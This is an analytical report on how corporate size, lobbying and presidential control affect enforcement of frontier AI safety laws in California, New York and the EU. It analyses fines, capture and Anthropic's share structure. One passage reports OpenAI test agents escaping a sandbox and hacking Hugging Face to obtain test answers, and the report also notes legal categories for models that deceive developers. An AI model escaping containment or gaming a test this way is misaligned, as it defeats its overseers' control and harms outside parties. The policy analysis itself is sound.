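# Whether Concentrated Corporate and Political Power Weakens the Enforcement of AI Safety Rules

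## What has to work for an AI safety rule to be enforced

AI safety rules are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to look for serious dangers in those models and report what they find to a public authority or the public. California's law, for example, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Such a rule changes what a company does only if breaking it has consequences. For that to happen, someone has to notice the breach, an official has to be willing to pursue it, and a court has to let the penalty stand. Critics of recent developments in the United States argue that concentrated power interferes with every one of these steps. They point to the developers' wealth and influence over legislators, the White House's growing control over regulators and developers, and the consolidation of news outlets under fewer owners.

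These rules bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Statutes define the category more precisely, by computing power. New York's law uses the amount of computation that went into training the model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), instead defines a frontier model as one that lies just beyond what the state can see, which is a more useful definition for enforcement.

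A company is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Publishing a policy does not by itself make a company accountable. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it had written for itself, and all but dropped a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. It could do this because the pledge was voluntary. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites this as a reason to have a judge independent of the companies. It also calls for the judge to be independent of governments, since they regulate when it suits them politically.

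As of December 2026, three American states and the European Union have binding rules for frontier developers. Of the state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's financial regulator will enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its requirement of yearly outside audits does not start until 2028, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though it describes dialogue with developers as its first tool.

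### From the written rule to the penalty

Suppose a law requires developers to report dangerous test results, and a developer gets one from a new model but tells nobody. What has to happen before the company faces any consequences?

First, the law has to cover the result. The first serious real case failed on this condition. According to Brookings, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all define such incidents identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs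 outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An alarming test score alone does not fall into any of the four categories.

The nearest existing duty, under California's SB 53, is milder. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that developers must share with the state, every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers largely decide how to make those assessments. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. This was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check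 what the companies say. The silent developer in the example may well have broken no American law.

In July 2026 something close to the example happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, with the usual safety filters off and inside a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had been more tentative, answering "arguably" no. They also identified a circularity in the law, since the duty to report depends on whether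 a model deceived its developer and whether catastrophic risk has risen, which are often impossible to determine without an investigation.

Even if the law covers the result, somebody outside the company has to find out about it, and an internal test leaves few traces. A regulator who doubts a car's safety can buy one and take it apart. Hadfield observes that outsiders cannot do this with the most advanced models, which companies build under trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements, so governments largely know only what developers have chosen to disclose. Detection otherwise depends on employees, auditors, journalists and victims.

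The Hugging Face affair gives some idea of how reliable these are. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly connected it with its own models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated, but with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German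 website. As for employees, Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of workers it protects.

If the agents had stayed in their sandbox, no victim would have raised the alarm and no reporter would have had a hijacked website to trace. In the developer example, too, there would be no victim to complain and no public evidence to trace. This may help explain why Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

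An official who knows of a breach does not have to act on it. Under SB 53, that decision belongs to California's attorney general. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). An outside group can make such an allegation, but it cannot impose the fine. The attorney general did sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, on 16 November, in a suit that Barmann (2026) calls "sweeping" in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. However, the statutes cited on the face of the complaint are the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are not specific to AI. A determined enforcer can sometimes use general laws like these where an AI safety rule has a gap.

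How determined an enforcer is depends partly on the risk to the people who bring the case. An agency head who can be fired for opening a case has a reason not to open it. For most of a century, American law let the president remove the leaders of some federal regulators, known as independent agencies, only for causes stated in law, and not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, with an exception for the Federal Reserve.

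Finally, the penalty has to matter to the company and survive an appeal. It can be something other than a fine. The California complaint also asks for an injunction, and the EU's AI Office may in serious cases ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company that earns most of its revenue from one or two models, a recall could well hurt more than the largest fine the statute allows.

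### The expected penalty

The economics of crime offers a compact way to put detection, action and penalty together. A company that is considering a breach faces an expected penalty of

P(detection) × P(action given detection) × penalty

where the middle term is the chance that an enforcer acts successfully once the breach has come to light, and the penalty is whatever remains of it after the appeals. Take some invented numbers. The fine for hiding a test result is $10 million, outsiders discover one hidden result in five, and the regulator successfully pursues half of those it learns about. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $1 million. If a report would delay a product launch and cost the developer $5 million, silence pays, even though the fine on paper is twice what the company gains.

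Because the terms are multiplied, moderate reductions in several of them greatly reduce the expected penalty. Halving all three, for example, cuts it to an eighth, in this case $125,000. Doubling the fine makes up for halving the chance of detection, but no fine is large enough to make up for a term that has fallen to zero.

The formula makes some important simplifications. Its terms affect one another: inspectors who expect their superiors to drop a case will look less hard for the next one, and a company facing a ruinous fine will spend more on lawyers. The formula also assumes that a rule has been broken, so it doesn't account for gaps in the rule itself. And companies sometimes disclose what no law compels them to. In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold in testing at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself,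 and said that it had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). Arnold and Llerena see a drawback in relying on voluntary disclosure, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

If the critics are right, each kind of concentrated power should weaken a particular part of enforcement. The size of developers should make penalties less effective, because a fine that would ruin a small firm is a minor expense for a very large one. It may also make breaches harder to detect, since much of the expertise needed to recognise them is inside a few companies. Industry influence over legislation should narrow what a rule covers before it becomes law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed. Agencies detect fewer breaches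 when they lose staff, and act on fewer of those they detect when they lose their independence. Consolidation of news ownership should leave fewer reporters looking for breaches, which would reduce public pressure on officials to respond.

A government that buys from AI companies and can also punish them may go easy on a favoured developer, which lowers the chance that it will act on a breach. It may also punish a company harshly for displeasing it over an unrelated matter, in which case the chance of a penalty is high but doesn't depend on whether the company broke the rule. Penalties deter a company only to the extent that it expects a larger penalty for breaking the rule than for complying, and that difference shrinks towards zero when political standing decides who is punished.

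### The claim and its rivals

Asterisk's May 2026 essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI governance should keep working after one of its institutions fails, just as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. It says AI laws that depend on the cooperation of the executive branch "will always make for more brittle governance". Its main example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded in its first week. It also cites the Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the administration's effort to override state AI laws, and its threats against broadcasters' licences. The essay does not treat these problems as unique to one president. It proposes spreading authority beyond the executive, and concedes that this would also slow down a future administration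 with good policies.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues that "a strong, expert, insulated regulator is not the enemy of the AI industry". In *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026), a column published a month after the *Slaughter* ruling, Mukunda reasons that AI companies need public trust and cannot supply it themselves. The column cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Mukunda adds that long-term investors can plan around strict rules, but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim.

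Mukunda and the Asterisk essay agree more about the problem than about the remedy. Mukunda wants a single expert federal agency and thinks rules that vary from state to state would be a nightmare for the industry, while the Asterisk essay counts state enforcers among the safeguards. Mukunda's reading of *Slaughter* also implies that such an agency would be hard to obtain. The Court justified its exception for the Federal Reserve by a long tradition of independence, and an AI regulator would have no such tradition.

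There are at least three rival views. One is that concentration makes supervision easier, because an inspector can know five large companies far better than five hundred small ones. Another is that powerful companies capture regulation, so strengthening the regulator mostly strengthens whoever controls it. A third is that presidential control is a form of accountability, because voters can dismiss a president but not a commissioner.

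A single episode rarely settles which of these views is right. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). People worried about capture can correctly point out that a very large company was proposing the terms of its own regulation, including a narrow definition of the incidents to be monitored, while people less worried can correctly reply that the change would close the gap the July attack had passed through. The dispute over presidential control is even harder to settle with evidence because it is partly about who should do the judging. Voters judge presidents only every four years and on everything at once, so one unreported test result is unlikely to affect their verdict much, even if they hear of it.

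## How the size and number of developers affect supervision and penalties

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks purchases of AI chips. Its records do not capture every chip. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said at an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) that three companies control two-thirds of the cloud computing capacity in the United States.

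The developers of frontier models are a different group from the five big owners of computing power, although Google and Meta belong to both. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half, but their share could grow a lot within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five big owners for their computing power, according to Epoch AI.

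Revenue has grown even faster. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times its revenue in the same period of 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November share sale implied a value of about $1.5 trillion and that OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation was $1.25 trillion. A regulator therefore faces a handful of very rich companies that compete hard and overtake one another, rather than a monopoly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

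### Who controls a developer

Shareholders of an ordinary listed company can vote out its directors when a fine or a scandal damages the company, but Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot. Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a jointly owned company. The public buys Class A shares, and the original filing states that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a vote.

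Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how durable this control is. New stock cannot dilute the Class F share, which lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. If most founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, so the public has a decisive say only when the founders are deadlocked.

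However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust is a real check, but Anthropic designed it, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He also sees the trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. The trust's governing agreement was not public in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

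Outside shareholders might not have used their votes for safety. Many would probably have pressed for faster growth, and directors they cannot remove are freer to hold back a profitable model. The founders also lose money when the company does. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company's value but hold half of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep the vote. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Where founders have such control, pressure to obey a safety rule has to come from their own judgement, from whoever appoints the board, or from outside the company.

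### Whether a few companies are easier to supervise

Concentration has practical advantages for a regulator. An agency that oversees five companies can assign a team to each for years and write rules that apply to only a few developers. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Such companies can afford to comply. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and the law mainly requires documents, such as a safety framework and a report with each new model. Because so few companies own the chips, their records would also be an obvious place to look for a large undeclared training run.

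These advantages depend on a regulator's legal right to inspect. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and can fine a developer that refuses. SB 53 contains no comparable power to test a model. A regulator that receives five sets of documents instead of fifty has less to read, but a hidden test result is no easier to find.

Having few developers can also limit what the public learns about safety incidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. With so few developers, almost any detail could identify the company, so the office may have to leave out much of what an outsider would want to know. Competitors could also provide information, since they have the knowledge to recognise a breach and a motive to complain about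 it. But a company has less reason to report a competitor if it profits from that competitor's success. Google, for example, builds models that compete with Anthropic's but owns non-voting shares in Anthropic, as does Amazon.

Fewer rivals might also mean less pressure to race, because a developer that pauses to run more tests loses less if two others can overtake it than if twenty can. Anthropic's filing gives little support to this idea. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company argues that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use its AI to develop better AI, and it will not slow development on its own. A few close competitors seem to be enough for a race, at least when each believes the prize is very large.

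### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect a few large companies to get their way. He argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more readily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker safety rule would save five developers $100 million each and cost 300 million people $5 each. The public would lose $1.5 billion, while the developers would gain only $500 million. But any one developer could fund a successful $20 million campaign alone and still come out $80 million ahead, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $5. Members of the public would also benefit from a successful campaign without joining it, which gives them another reason to leave the work to others.

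*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this argument to technology. It says that if companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, new rules will tend to protect established firms from newcomers. It therefore concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. The danger to newcomers seems smaller under SB 53, because its revenue threshold exempts young companies from the main duties. Olson's argument also depends on the members of the small group wanting the same thing. Developers share an interest in low fines, but one with a large compliance department may well favour a duty that a rival would find expensive.

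Governments have reasons to be lenient with companies they rely on. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Part of a developer's business could therefore fall outside the state's rule if it does enough defence work. Governments also depend on large AI companies through the wider economy. A market analyst told Xinhua that a sustained fall in Anthropic's share price could trigger a broader reassessment of what AI companies are worth. An official considering a recall would have to consider the effect on pension funds as well as safety, which would not be a concern with a small firm.

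Regulators' lack of expertise may be the hardest of these problems to solve through legislation. Regulators who do not understand a technology turn for guidance to people who do, and in this field a few companies employ many of them. A public agency can raise salaries, but it cannot offer shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Staff cuts at the agencies widen the gap. Letting industry pay for the regulator's experts creates another problem, which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, describes in a study of the US Food and Drug Administration. According to one 2022 estimate, fees from drug companies pay for 65% of that agency's work. The agency negotiates with the industry over how it will use the money and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. Even so, it can keep a product off the market until it is satisfied, a power that no AI regulator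 in the United States has by statute.

### What the maximum fines amount to

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of the developer's size. The cap applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

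The maximum penalties in both states were once higher. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments to SB 53. New York's amendment reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The European Union ties its fines to the size of the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any developer with turnover above €500 million. The limit depends on turnover, not profit, which matters in an industry where large companies still lose money. Anthropic made a net loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue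 but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

These fines can be compared with the company's revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives a more exact figure for the quarter of $16.95 billion, which is about $184 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $1.5 billion.

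Suppose a developer with this revenue gets an alarming test result that the law requires it to report. Hiding the result would let it launch a model two weeks earlier and raise its revenue by 4% during those two weeks, which is worth about $100 million. If the chance of detection is 25% and the chance of successful action after detection is 40%, the overall chance that the company pays a penalty is 10%. All three percentages are invented for illustration. If political pressure or a staff shortage halves the chance of successful action to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%.

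| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine if the chance of action is 40% | Expected fine if the chance of action is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| European Union, AI Act | about $1.5 billion | about $150 million | about $75 million |

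Halving the chance of action halves the expected fine under every law, but it changes the company's best choice only in Europe. The expected fine there falls from above the $100 million gain to below it, so a developer that cared only about money would report the result before the drop and hide it afterward. In California and New York it would hide the result either way, even if detection and punishment were certain, because a $1 million fine is a hundredth of what it gains. The enforcer's independence therefore matters most where the penalty is large. Where fines are as low as California's, an independent attorney general deters a company of this size mainly through other means, such as bad publicity, court orders and suits under general laws.

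The cuts to the American maximum fines matter more for smaller developers than for the largest ones. Under the original $10 million maximum, the expected fine in the example would have been $1 million, still trivial beside a gain of $100 million. But on the same assumptions, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, right at the law's threshold, would gain only about $770,000 by launching two weeks early, so the original maximum would have deterred it, while the present one does not. The largest developers had already grown so much that a fixed fine of either size was too small to deter them.

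These calculations assume the maximum fine for a single violation. A court might count several violations in one episode, but in the example it would take about a thousand maximum fines under SB 53 for the expected penalty to match the gain. The European figure could easily be too high, because the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, hear its side first and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

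Rapid growth also weakens the European fine, because a fine based on the preceding year's turnover lags behind a company's current revenue until growth slows. If the preceding year means the year before the Commission's decision, a fine imposed in 2026 would depend on revenue in 2025. Anthropic's revenue that year was about $3.9 billion, if we work back from the reported growth rates and assume that the fourth quarter was no better than the third. The maximum fine would then be about $120 million and the expected fine in the example about $12 million, far too little to deter.

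Some penalties grow with the company. California's earlier frontier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. The AI Now Institute argues that many AI firms have grown so large that federal penalties are "little more than a budget line", and considers control over market entry more promising. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, an order that held back a tenth of its sales for one week would cost it about $129 million in revenue, and no legislature would have to guess the right amount in advance. But an order that hurts the company more also hurts its customers more, which gives officials another reason to hesitate to issue it.

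### When developers agree to slow down

Olson's reasoning applies to restraint as well as lobbying. Five companies could agree to slow down much more easily than fifty could. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. But competition law exists to prevent conduct like competitors agreeing to hold back a product.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since executives may publicly express the same opinion without having made one. If they do prove it, good intentions may not be much of a defence. In *National Society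 of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition might lead to unsafe buildings.

American law treats joint lobbying far more leniently. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have generally been free to campaign together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals. The same five developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for weaker safety rules with little legal risk, but could face a lawsuit for agreeing to test their models for an extra month.

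Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would remove a real deterrent to cooperation, but it would also let a few dominant companies discuss how quickly to release their products, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a pause for safety from one that protected profits. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the government considers acceptable, but private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers could still sue. A federal law that required every developer to pause in the same circumstances would avoid the conflict,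 because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

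## Lobbying, campaign money and the writing of AI rules

OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying members of Congress in 2025. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story, attributes the figure to Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double. These totals are tiny compared with the companies' revenue, and they cover everything the companies lobby about, not just AI safety.

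Legislators can learn useful things from lobbyists, including which duties a company could not carry out. Lobbying weakens enforcement when it removes the parts of a rule that would have exposed or punished a breach. Distinguishing this from helpful lobbying requires some idea of what the rule would have looked like without the lobbying, and economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how to work that out.

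### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry acquires in exchange for votes and money, because the state can do things for a company that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping out newcomers or hampering a substitute product. Many economists had previously treated regulation as a government remedy for market failure. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and he found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where the average rail haul was long and the railways had less to lose.

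The theory is easy to over-apply, because an industry may be pleased with a rule that is simply sensible, without having captured the regulator. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore sets a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things: what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute; that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted; and that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. The book also treats capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak if the regulation still does some good, but less than it would have done without capture.

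Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that it often arises through ordinary contact between officials and the companies they oversee. Officials who lack the companies' expertise are especially prone to it.

Regulatory capture can make a rule weaker or stricter. An industry that doesn't want a rule tries to weaken it, for example by narrowing a duty to report dangers to a duty to report deaths. Established companies may instead welcome a strict rule that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Making a rule stricter counters the weakening but can exclude more of these rivals. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules are vulnerable to both kinds of capture.

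Nobody has settled what an adequate safety test for a frontier model is, so a regulator that needs a standard will probably borrow one from a developer. The developer can offer a lenient standard, or a strict one that matches what it already does. Many compliance costs are also fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If a set of tests and documents costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

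### What researchers have measured

Studies of the AI industry's influence have mostly catalogued the ways it tries to shape policy. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and sorted their answers into channels of influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies help decide which problems policymakers think about at all, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews identified channels worth studying but could not show how often each is used successfully, and experts who follow the same debates may share the same mistaken impressions.

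Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from the literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives, especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and what they call elusion of law, meaning violations or contentious interpretations of laws such as those on privacy, copyright and competition.

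This count measures the attempts at influence that journalists reported. A chief executive who tells a summit that red tape will kill innovation adds a case whether or not any official changes a draft. News articles also over-represent what companies do in public, and the meetings that affected policy may well have gone unreported. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 249 cases are mainly evidence of whether the industry acted. Showing that policy changed as a result would require comparing successive drafts, with some evidence of who asked for what.

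When a US federal agency plans a rule or requests information, anyone can usually submit a comment, and most agencies publish what they receive. Legal scholars have worried that well-funded companies use comments to swamp officials with technical material, which Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in AI policy. They collected comments on 40 proposals and requests from 10 agencies, discarded mass-produced duplicates and attachments under two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

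Businesses cited less in their comments than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

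This is decent evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they have an information advantage, since a developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything and still tell the agency something it could not have learned elsewhere. Tran and colleagues did not trace the comments' effect on final rules, and they point out that the industry also has far more access than other groups to lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence through comments, while one study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments accompanied no change to the binding text.

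### The amendment of New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act suits the Carpenter and Moss test because it has two versions to compare. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under a procedure peculiar to New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass specified changes afterwards. Hochul signed the original on those terms in December 2025, after reportedly threatening to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

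The changes went well beyond the cut in fines. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, compared the bill with Hochul's opening proposal, which used the text of California's SB 53 almost word for word. The bill had prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The proposal dropped this ban and required developers to publish their safety standards and test results, but they could still release a model that failed. It also covered only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, instead of those that spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models, so a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would escape the main duties. The final version left out both the ban and the spending threshold.

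The most important change for enforcement is to incident reporting. The original bill required a developer to report when it had demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of harm. The amended law mostly requires a report only after harm has occurred, apart from the narrow category for models that deceive their developers. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, gives the example of a hacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model outside its developer's control. The original bill required a report of any such theft, but the amended law requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury.

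The public interest arguably required that the state learn of dangers while it could still act to prevent disasters. On that view, the original reporting duty was clearly better. The public seems to have agreed. The San Francisco Public Press reports polls in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill.

The ban on unreasonably risky models is harder to judge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and a developer could fairly ask how anyone would decide which risks were unreasonable. The public also has an interest in consistency between states. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California because it would give companies clearer expectations in the absence of federal action. But consistency does not explain why New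 York had to adopt the weaker text.

The law clearly moved towards what the industry wanted. Hochul's proposal would have removed key provisions that technology companies opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). But legislative leaders strengthened the proposal before she signed, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's financial regulator gained broad power to make further rules. Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the bill's language to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources, but Hochul's proposal did not reflect those preferences.

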